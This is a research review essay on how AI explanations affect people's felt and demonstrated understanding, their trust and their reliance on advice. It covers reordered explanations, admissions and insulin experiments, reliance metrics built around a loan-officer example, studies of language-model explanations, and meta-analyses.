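Better understanding does not always make people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, changed understanding by reordering the sentences in explanations while keeping the wording the same. Their 122 participants first wrote down how they interpreted four offers, such as a phone plan and a meal-kit service. Software used these texts to estimate a profile of the kinds of information each person emphasised, for example price or travel. Participants then received recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert, each with a six-sentence explanation. The order of the sentences followed the participant's own profile, another participant's profile, the average profile of everyone else, or a language model's choice based on the participant's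 own profile.

| Order of the sentences | Correct answers about the explanation | Agreed that they understood it | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profile | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average profile | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Language model | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

Felt understanding and test results both rose considerably when the order suited the reader, but acceptance did not. Acceptance was lowest for people's own order, although the differences were well within the range of chance. The experiment collected only 122 answers about acceptance for each order, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Participants decided whether to accept before they answered the comprehension questions or rated their understanding, so neither could have influenced the decision.

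These results are compatible with Cadario and colleagues' findings because the explanations here described the event, not the recommender. Someone who understands that a concert is expensive and far away has good reason to stay at home. An explanation of an AI system can also give people good reason not to use it, as in the postcode example. The diagrams in Cadario and colleagues' experiments contained nothing that would put a patient off, so the experiments tested felt understanding only alongside neutral or good news.

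Employees may even defer more to a system they understand less. MIT Sloan describes a retail study in which employees who allocate stock overruled an algorithm they could interpret but did not question a less intelligible one. They knew their peers had helped to develop and test the second algorithm, which reduced their uncertainty about it. The algorithms therefore differed in more than intelligibility, and employees may have accepted the second because they had confidence in their colleagues.

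### From first use to continued use

A click on Cadario and colleagues' advertisement opened SkinVision's page in the Google Play store. To adopt the app, a person would still have to install it, photograph a mole and come back to check it again. More clicks need not mean more installations. Suppose that a fifth of the people who clicked on the basic advertisement installed the app, but only a tenth of those who clicked on the explanatory one did, because many of them were merely curious. The basic version would then produce 0.66 installations per 100 displays and the explanatory one 0.64, even though the explanatory one's click rate was nearly twice as high.

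Uptake can be low even when a service is free. In 2019, a Dutch health insurer offered 2.2 million adults free access to an app for detecting skin cancer. Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues (2023), in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, analysed 18,960 people who had completed at least one successful assessment. That is less than 1 percent of those with access, although the analysis may not have included every user. Many of the others may have had no mole that worried them, or may never have heard of the offer, and explaining the algorithm would not have changed either. By contrast, participants in Cadario and colleagues' experiments were shown the service and only had to say whether they would use it.

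Studies of AI at work distinguish more carefully between trying a tool and continuing to use it. *When Less Is More* (2026) examined a company that opened an AI assistant to its staff in March 2025. Few employees used it voluntarily. After the company required 200 queries, a large share of those who had never used the assistant tried it. Some may only have been trying to meet the target, so their first use does not necessarily mean that the assistant had become part of their regular work. The requirement also increased first use without any explanation, so a rise in use is weak evidence that felt understanding has changed.

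*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) followed Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two tools that write software from typed instructions. Using records of developers' behavior, it found that the factors that predict whether a developer tries a tool differ from those that predict whether they keep using it. The study cites a review of 25 earlier studies of AI adoption in software development, in which all the empirical work used surveys, interviews, focus groups or one-off laboratory tasks. If skin-cancer apps are similar, an explanation that persuades people to try one may not affect whether they still use it after a few false alarms.

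Researchers can also follow people for longer after randomly assigning them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a field experiment in which scientists who had previously made little use of language models were randomly assigned to receive AI-generated feedback on their work or not. Over the next twelve months, those assigned to receive it adopted language models slightly more, a relative increase of 5.29 percent. The experiment varied the scientists' experience of AI, so it does not show whether felt understanding contributed to the increase. In a comparable study of a skin-cancer app, researchers would randomly give new users different diagrams, ask how well they feel they understand the algorithm, and count how many are still photographing their moles a year later.

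## Experiments that compare felt with demonstrated understanding

Cadario and colleagues did not test what people had learned from their diagrams. Other experiments test this by asking participants to predict what a system will do or to identify the factor behind a decision. Researchers who measure both felt and demonstrated understanding can see which one an explanation changes and which one is associated with trust.

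### Which kind of understanding changes

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, asked 199 people to study an algorithm for university admissions. The algorithm weights an applicant's attributes, adds them up, and sorts the applicant into one of four classes, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants saw a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up, while others saw only the attributes and the decision. Both interfaces came in a static version and an interactive one, which let people change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision change. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

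Participants then answered 12 test questions, such as which of three applicants had the best chance of admission. Participants could guess that better grades help, so Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some attributes and asked what effect increasing them would have. Participants also rated their agreement with "I understand the admission algorithm" and answered questions about trust. The table shows each group's difference from the control group, which averaged 4.63 correct answers, 4.70 for felt understanding and 4.46 for trust.

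| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Felt understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, with chart | 2.87 | 0.69 | 0.05 (n.s.) | 7.07 |
| Interactive, no chart | 2.31 | 0.64 | 0.24 (n.s.) | 5.23 |
| Static, with chart | 1.34 | 0.30 (n.s.) | 0.24 (n.s.) | 2.71 (n.s.) |
| Static, no chart | 0.55 (n.s.) | 0.28 (n.s.) | 0.02 (n.s.) | 1.06 (n.s.) |

n.s. = not significant at the 5 percent level.

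Averaged over the rows, interactivity added about 1.6 correct answers and 0.4 points of felt understanding. The chart added 0.7 correct answers but only 0.04 points of felt understanding, so a questionnaire alone would have shown almost no benefit from it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart exposed the algorithm's complexity, so people underestimated how much they had learned. They report larger effects on correct answers (2.06 for interactivity and 1.09 for the chart), but their regression appears to count the control group among the static interfaces without a chart.

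Felt understanding can also rise more than it should. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments in which healthy people imagined having type 1 diabetes. A fictitious system advised them to take a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. One group got rules, such as the temperature above which the advice would have been different. Another got two similar past situations, one for each kind of advice, and a third got no explanation. The 45 participants in the first experiment then had to predict the advice in 30 new situations and identify the factor that decided it.

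Rules made people better at identifying the factor, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions. People with rules still felt more strongly that they understood the system than people without explanations did. Their better knowledge of the factor partly justified this feeling, but the argument that understanding makes people less uncertain about relying on a system depends on prediction, which the rules did not significantly improve. People without explanations already identified the factor correctly nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by guessing, so the test left limited room for improvement on that task.

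In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested explanations that gave almost no information. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan a diet for their "mother". For one group, the app explained that it needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Eight of the ten people in this group felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten who got real explanations and two of the ten who got none. Nine people in the first group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did all ten who got real explanations and two who got none.

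These groups are tiny, and Eiband and colleagues only describe the answers. They gave no comprehension test, though people with empty explanations probably couldn't have learned anything about the calculation. However, both the real and the empty explanations included a promise that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation". Four people in each of these groups chose the recommended salad for lunch, and nobody did in the group without explanations. All four who chose it after empty explanations said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so the promise may have influenced them more than any feeling of understanding.

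Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them, so poor explanations do not always reassure people. Perhaps people can see when an explanation of a picture is strange but find nothing to object to in a smoothly worded sentence about "the algorithm".

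### Felt understanding after a test

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tracked how people rated their own understanding over a series of tasks. Much like the loan officer, participants acted as lenders on a fictional platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of default. Details that raised the estimate were marked in red, and those that lowered it in blue. One group of 107 people took part online, and another 40 took part on a video call with a moderator. After exploring the table, participants wrote out how the AI made its predictions, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each step.

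| Rating after | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the estimates without colours | 4.33 | not asked |
| Exploring the coloured table | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing an explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group averaged 2.66 correct answers out of eight, and the moderated group averaged 2.85. Six questions had five options and two had three, so guessing would give an average of 6/5 + 2/3 = 1.87, which means participants had learned only a little.

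People lowered their ratings of their own understanding only after they saw how many answers they had got wrong, not after taking the test. They had evidently not noticed their mistakes while answering. A loan officer may never get this kind of correction, because the software shows its recommendation before the officer has tried to predict it, and a recommendation can seem obvious once it is on the screen.

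The fall in ratings may not be due to illusion alone. Most questions required people to place the estimated risk within a band of about 20 percentage points. Chromik and colleagues had told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and someone could understand that and still choose the wrong band. The test may also have made people define understanding more strictly. Everyone in the online group saw the plain table first, so the initial rise from 4.33 to 4.75 could have come from more time with the data.

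The moderated group's ratings dropped after participants wrote the explanation, as in classic studies of the illusion of explanatory depth, but the online group's ratings hardly changed. Moderated participants spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing, while online participants spent 6.7. Asking users to explain a system to themselves may correct their confidence only if they make an effort.

The timing of a rating of understanding can affect how well it matches a test score. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of recommendations for groups, participants rated their understanding both before and after six test questions, and the analysis uses the later rating. Chromik and colleagues' results suggest that the timing matters little if participants don't learn their scores. If they do, the rating partly repeats the score, and the two will correlate more closely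 than they would for ordinary users, who never get a score.

### Which kind goes with trust

In the admissions experiment, people with the best interface answered 7.5 questions correctly instead of 4.6, but their trust was almost the same. Some of their comments suggest that this was because they had objections that learning how the weights add up does not address. One participant thought the algorithm was reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others wanted to make their case to a person or thought an algorithm would miss exceptions.

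This result is weaker evidence against the pathway from felt understanding to trust than it appears. Felt understanding rose by 0.69 points with that interface. If each point added 0.6 points of trust, as in the loan example, trust should have risen by 0.41. The standard error for trust was 0.26, so the confidence interval of about −0.46 to 0.56 includes that increase. Cheng and colleagues also write that trust did not depend on how well people comprehended, but their published regressions relate trust to the interface, not to test scores.

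The same regressions contain a more awkward result for the chain. Participants had reported their technical literacy, meaning their familiarity with common algorithms and their programming experience. Each extra point of it went with 0.59 points more felt understanding and 0.56 points more trust, but not with more correct answers (−0.31, not significant). A bachelor's degree went with 1.11 more correct answers and with no significant difference in felt understanding or trust. (Because of the way the model handles the interfaces, these figures describe people in the control group and those with the static interface without a chart.)

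People who consider themselves good with technology thus felt they understood the algorithm and also trusted it, but they did no better on the test. Sequential ignorability rules out this sort of shared influence, which here was large enough to detect with a few survey questions.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which explanations did raise trust. Participants judged from photos of food whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. With explanations, felt understanding rose from 3.67 to 3.84 on a five-point scale, trust from 3.17 to 3.56, and correct decisions from 68 to 74 percent. Correct decisions are only indirect evidence of understanding the AI, since someone who knows a lot about food can decide correctly without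 understanding it.

All three measures rose, as the chain predicts, but the sizes of the increases do not fit it. For felt understanding to account for the whole gain in trust, each extra point of felt understanding would have to add 0.39 / 0.17 = 2.3 points of trust, several times the coefficients in other studies. Most of the gain probably came from something else. The comparison is also rough, because only 19 people received advice without explanations and the statistical tests appear to treat the 2,016 answers as independent although they came from 84 people. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and obtained the same main results.

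They also compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar plates for which the AI had the fat content, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Felt understanding did not differ between them, but people trusted the AI more with the lists (3.68 against 3.44). However, they dealt with the AI's mistakes less well with the lists, answering correctly 48 percent of the time when its advice was wrong, against 63 percent with the examples.

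The preference reversed in a separate experiment where 183 people had to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own. Trust was higher with the examples (3.55 against 3.40), and people predicted 64 percent of decisions correctly with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think a prediction task forces people to study explanations they would otherwise skim. Eleven people who made their own decisions while thinking aloud also mostly preferred the examples, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention. Prediction tests may therefore measure what people can understand when they have to try, which could be more than they understand in everyday use.

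Explanations can lead people to follow advice without raising their felt or demonstrated understanding much. In the first insulin experiment, examples did not significantly raise felt understanding or either test score. In the second, with 45 different people, both rules and examples led participants to follow the system more often, including when it was wrong, and neither significantly improved their decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues did not measure trust directly, but several participants said afterwards that the examples inspired it.

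### When both rise together

Felt and demonstrated understanding both rose with the interactive admissions tool, and with the insulin rules when the test asked about the deciding factor. They also rose together in Munduku and Negre's study of recommendations when the order of the sentences suited the reader. In each case, the explanation contained true information of the kind the test asked about. Users of the admissions tool changed an applicant's scores and watched the decision, then answered questions about such changes. The insulin rules named the deciding factor, and Munduku and Negre's questions were about the text itself.

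Felt and demonstrated understanding diverged when people had to infer a general rule from individual cases. Chromik and colleagues showed participants which details had mattered for particular loans, then asked them about new ones. Several participants in the insulin experiments said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations. Most charts for loan officers are local explanations of this kind, so they may well leave officers overconfident in their ability to predict the model's decisions.

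Baer and colleagues used their highlighted curves to test how much the accuracy of an explanation matters. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without it. One group saw highlighting that covered exactly the part of the curve that determined the class. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it was in the right place. On average, the four groups predicted 69.0, 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 percent of the decisions correctly, respectively, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even with perfect highlighting, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern that separated the classes.

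Guessing partly explains why people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was perfect. If everyone guesses on 20 questions, the share they get right has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112. The observed standard deviation in the group with the worst highlighting was 0.125, so most of the differences between people were luck, which no rating could have tracked. In the 85 percent group it was 0.179, so some people did predict better than others. Their ratings still did not reliably reflect this, although 51 people are too few to rule out a modest correlation.

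This is a problem for explanations written by language models, because readers usually cannot tell whether a fluent text is accurate. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) warns that plausible natural-language explanations can lead users to form faulty mental models if they do not reflect a model's reasoning. Because Truss and colleagues did not test comprehension, the gains in felt understanding and trust from their texts neither confirm nor overturn the earlier experiments. They could have used a test from *Conversational Explanations* (2025), where participants rated their comprehension and trust and also had to choose the most accurate of three classification models. If the texts had helped people choose the better model, the extra trust would have been easier to justify.

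### What a model with only felt understanding leaves open

In studies that measure both kinds of understanding, the correlation between them is usually low. In the first insulin experiment, felt understanding correlated at −0.007 with how well participants predicted the advice and at 0.192 with how well they identified the deciding factor. Schuff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 for perceived predictability, and Verheyden and colleagues found 0.26 for their fairness dashboard. Even at 0.26, the ratings account for about 7 percent of the variance in test scores.

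Small samples and short tests make these figures uncertain. With 45 people, the confidence interval around −0.007 runs from about −0.30 to 0.29. Measurement error also weakens correlations. If the dashboard study's ratings had a reliability of 0.8 and its test had a reliability of 0.6 (both assumed values), the correlation without measurement error would be 0.26 / √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.38.

Correlations across a whole experiment can also make ratings look more informative than they are. Across the insulin experiment, felt understanding correlated with identifying the factor at 0.192, apparently because the group with rules scored higher on both measures. Within each group, the correlation was −0.12 for rules, 0.06 for examples and −0.39 for no explanation. None of these was significant in groups of about 15, but they provide no evidence that the people who felt they understood best actually did.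 A mediation analysis estimates *b* from differences among people within the same group, where felt and demonstrated understanding matched least.

Consider what this means for a survey that measures only felt understanding (*M*) and trust (*T*). If demonstrated understanding (*D*) correlates with felt understanding at *r*<sub>MD</sub>, its correlation with trust must lie between

*r*<sub>MD</sub> × *r*<sub>MT</sub> ± √((1 − *r*<sub>MD</sub>²) × (1 − *r*<sub>MT</sub>²))

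In Rehman's survey, felt understanding and trust correlated at 0.582. Taking 0.26 for the correlation between felt and demonstrated understanding gives

0.26 × 0.582 ± √(0.932 × 0.661) = 0.15 ± 0.79

so demonstrated understanding could correlate with trust at anything from −0.63 to 0.94. The extremes are unlikely, but the survey is equally compatible with a world where the people who understand a system best trust it most and one where they trust it least. Felt and demonstrated understanding would have to correlate above √(1 − 0.582²) = 0.81 before the survey could guarantee even a positive relationship. None of the studies comes close to that, with or without a correction for measurement error.

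The relationship could be negative when a system has faults to discover, as in Schuff and colleagues' study of a program that labels reviews. A bank that surveys its loan officers on felt understanding and trust might predict quite well how many plan to use the software. But it would have to test the officers to find out whether those who trust the software most can also anticipate its decisions.

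## Experiments and meta-analyses on reliance and decision accuracy

An officer who cannot predict the software's decisions may still catch some of its mistakes, for instance by noticing that it misread an applicant's income. To study this, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong and record their decisions.

Questionnaires are only a rough guide to how much people rely on AI advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so it accounted for 18 percent of the variance. People who reported more reliance also used the AI's explanations somewhat more often, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. Neither measure of reliance shows whether the advice people followed was right.

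### Switching to correct advice and resisting wrong advice

A simple measure of appropriate reliance is how often people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that a person who agrees with correct advice may have reached the same answer alone. They therefore ask participants to decide, show them the AI's advice, and let them decide again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out their two measures case by case:

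- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases where they started wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all cases where they started right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a loan officer working alone is right on 70 of 100 applications, the software is right on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated.

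| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | 56 | 14 |
| Officer wrong at first | 24 | 6 |

If the officer switches in 18 of the 24 cases where the software could help, RAIR is 0.75. If they keep their own answer in 7 of the 14 cases where it could mislead them, RSR is 0.50. Assuming the officer never changes an answer the software agrees with, they make 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 correct decisions.

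If a chart made the officer more inclined to follow the software, they might switch in 21 of the 24 cases, raising RAIR to 0.88, but keep their own answer in only 4 of the 14, lowering RSR to 0.29. The officer would still make 56 + 21 + 4 = 81 correct decisions. Counting only correct decisions would therefore show no effect from the chart, although the officer would accept three more of the software's errors.

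Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on 200 participants. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), the explanations affected how often people switched to correct advice (RAIR) but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice (RSR). *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a pattern closer to the chart example. Explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations and a lower RSR than no explanation. Both differences are imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for the drop in RSR runs from 1.0 to 24.6 percent, so the harm could be trivial or serious.

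In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants had high RAIR and low RSR scores whether the stakes were high or low. Those who took longer to decide resisted wrong advice more often but switched to correct advice less often. Slower decisions were therefore associated with less reliance overall rather than better judgement about when to rely.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people asked for an initial answer may anchor on it, and that many real decisions have no such step. A loan officer, for example, usually sees the recommendation together with the application. Without an initial answer, researchers cannot tell which decisions the advice changed. But if they assign explanations at random, they can still compare how often each group follows right and wrong advice, because the groups should agree with the AI by chance equally often.

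Researchers have not settled on a definition of appropriate reliance either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main views and finds little research on whether they are valid across domains. One difficulty is that some errors are undetectable. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all the software's errors are random and it is more accurate than the officer, the officer does best by always following it. Their RSR would then be zero, even though they made no avoidable mistakes.

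### How following more advice changes accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues separate how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. Suppose that the software is right with probability *p*, and that the officer follows it at rate *f* whether it is right or wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, the officer is correct after following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so

accuracy = *fp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)

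The first four rows of the table use this formula. In the last row, the officer can partly tell right advice from wrong.

| Software is right | Officer follows right advice | Officer follows wrong advice | Correct decisions per 100 | Software errors accepted per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 62 | 14 |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 74 | 18 |
| 40% | 70% | 70% | 46 | 42 |
| 40% | 90% | 90% | 42 | 54 |
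| 80% | 90% | 50% | 82 | 10 |

If the software is right 80 percent of the time, following it more often raises the officer's accuracy from 62 to 74 percent, even though the officer accepts four more errors per 100 cases. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, the same change lowers accuracy from 46 to 42 percent. Each extra percentage point of following changes accuracy by 2*p* − 1 points, where *p* is the proportion of cases the software gets right. That is 0.6 points when the software is 80 percent accurate and −0.2 when it is 40 percent accurate.

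An explanation that only raises trust can therefore improve decisions without making anyone better at spotting mistakes. This is why Schoeffer and colleagues argue that decision accuracy alone is not enough to judge an explanation. How often people follow the software is not enough either. If the software is right on seven of ten applications and the officer follows it on seven, the officer could make anywhere from four to ten correct decisions, depending on which seven.

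The officer in the last row follows 82 percent of all recommendations. Someone who followed 82 percent at random would be right only 69 percent of the time, so the officer's ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones adds about 13 percentage points of accuracy. The officer also does slightly better than the software alone, because they catch 10 errors and reject only 8 correct recommendations.

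That advantage disappears if the software improves and the officer's habits stay the same. If the software were right 95 percent of the time, the officer would catch 2.5 errors per 100 cases but reject 9.5 correct recommendations, which would leave the officer only 88 percent accurate. As a system becomes more accurate, people have to be more selective about overriding it for their overrides to help.

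Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person alone and the person working with the AI. In those conditions, people gain by following the AI more, whatever the explanation contains. Their own experiments instead used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Schoeffer and colleagues count these experiments among those where explanations changed how often people followed the AI's advice, whether or not it was right.

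### Explanations from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these reasons affect reliance. In their experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional model called Theta, which answered half of them correctly. Its responses came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

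The table shows how often people agreed with Theta. The last column is the average of their accuracy on questions Theta got right and their accuracy on questions it got wrong.

| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
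| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The evidence is stronger for right answers, where agreement rose by 11 points. Agreement with wrong answers rose by 4.6 points, which could be due to chance, since a rough calculation that treats the responses as independent gives a margin of error of about 6 points. The explanations may have helped people slightly in telling right answers from wrong ones, since agreement rose more for right answers, but that difference could also be due to chance.

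Because Theta was right exactly half of the time, following it more often could not by itself change accuracy (2*p* − 1 = 0). Sources raised accuracy from 44.5 to 52.6 percent, so the whole gain came from people better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, and this difference was statistically significant.

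An experiment with a model that is right half of the time cannot show which design is best for a much more accurate one, because the best design could change with accuracy. If people agreed with right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, a model that was right 90 percent of the time would lead to 72 percent correct answers with explanations and 69 percent with sources. The two designs would do equally well with a model that was right about 75 percent of the time. This calculation is not in the article, and people would probably follow a model more as they learned that it was reliable.

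The choice of questions also matters. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. This explains why participants agreed with wrong answers more than right ones when they saw no explanation or sources. Someone who knew more about the subject might have found the flaws in the explanations.

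Participants also rated how well Theta's response justified its answer. On a seven-point scale, an explanation raised this rating from 2.58 to 5.52 when the answer was right and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong. Participants therefore rated justifications for wrong answers almost as highly as those for right ones. With sources alone, the ratings differed more: 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones.

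Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people gave the correct answer 37.0 percent of the time if they clicked on a source and 24.2 percent if they did not. Those who clicked may already have been more careful or more doubtful, so reading the sources may account for only part of the difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every source a language model provides.

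Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained inconsistencies, and Kim and colleagues had not assigned them at random, so the difference may have arisen because those three questions were easier to get right.

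These explanations gave reasons for an answer, whereas the loan officer's chart describes how the software reached its recommendation. Users don't always notice the difference. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them took its responses to describe, at least partly, how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this idea. A plausible argument about Brazil's population could therefore make someone feel that they understand the model. Kim and colleagues did not ask the 308 participants about that feeling, so the experiment cannot show whether it contributed to their reliance.

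Longer explanations can make people more confident without making them better judges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. In the experiments on length, which involved 179 of them, the shortest responses gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. The long ones added reasons and had median lengths of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those without reasons.

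Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people distinguished correct from incorrect answers, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses without reasons, with moderate statistical evidence of no difference between them. The models' internal probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers far better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

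The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, and the questions included many that they got wrong. Newer models have overtaken these, so the exact gap may have changed. But the effect of length depends on how people read, so it is less likely to disappear as models improve.

People were better at judging whether the model's answers were correct when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, as in "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this benefit by keeping only the responses in their data where the two happened to match. Calibration and discrimination both improved, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. These questions had four options, so someone who rightly doubted the model's answer still had to choose among three others. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer is enough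 to be right. The loan officer may therefore benefit more from knowing when to doubt the software than someone who asks a chatbot an open question.

### Good and bad AI, and visible reasoning

If explanations help people calibrate their trust, they should increase the difference in trust between a good system and a bad one. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) has a design that can test this. Participants in a loan-approval game used one AI that was right about 90 percent of the time and another that was right about 65 percent of the time. They saw no explanation, a list of important features, a more detailed explanation, or one they could question.

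Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with the feature list, 3.87 with detailed explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. These averages combine the two AIs, so they do not show whether trust became better calibrated. Sunny writes that people more readily accepted even the bad AI if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, which would be concerning. The game logged people's decisions, but the published results include neither accuracy nor how often people followed each AI.

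The study also had only 15 participants, or about four for each type of explanation. Sunny's statement that experts had calibrated trust in both systems is based on even fewer people. The trust ratings are a reason to run a larger experiment, but weak evidence by themselves.

More trust could have improved decisions even with the bad AI. If explanations had led people to follow advice 90 percent of the time instead of 70, regardless of its quality, accuracy in yes-or-no decisions would have risen from 66 to 82 percent with the good AI and from 56 to 62 percent with the bad one. Following a poor adviser more often helps someone who was rejecting its advice at random, as long as the adviser is right more than half the time. But someone who decides correctly 75 percent of the time alone would do better to ignore the bad AI.

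*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested the effect of adding explanations in ordinary language to AI advice based on several kinds of data, and reports results separately for right and wrong advice. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within the range of chance.

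People did not catch more errors, so the gain must have come from following correct advice more often. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice, and the article warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. The accuracy formula predicts such a gain when an explanation makes people follow a reasonably good AI slightly more often.

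Some language models now also display a chain of reasoning before the answer. Because this looks like a record of how the model decided, it could raise felt understanding more than a list of supporting facts does. Atf and Lewis, citing work by Turpin, write that such step-by-step explanations may not represent the model's actual reasons for a prediction. A user who checks the steps may find errors in the argument, but cannot assume that the model relied on those steps.

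Users may also check an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers whose decisions and reasoning match their own to different degrees. In the loan example, the officer and the software made the same mistake on six applications. If displayed reasoning made the officer more confident in these decisions, neither RAIR nor RSR would change, because both measures leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer.

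### Meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect, which is useful when the individual studies are small and disagree. To isolate the effect of explanations, it needs to compare people who get AI advice with explanations to people who get the same advice without them. People who get both may do much better than people who get no help, but most of that benefit could come from the advice.

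*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) makes both comparisons for classification tasks, using 27 articles. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) used only nine. Atf and Lewis studied trust instead of performance. They combined correlations between explainability and trust, so their analysis had no comparison group.

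The table gives correlations for trust and standardised mean differences for performance. A standardised mean difference of 0.5 means the averages of two groups are half a standard deviation apart. *I*² is the share of the variation between results that is not due to sampling error.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Compared with | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
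| Atf and Lewis (90 studies) | Trust | No comparison group | *r* = 0.196 (0.174 to 0.218) | 78% |
| Haag (27 articles) | Correct decisions | AI advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| Haag | Correct decisions | No AI | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
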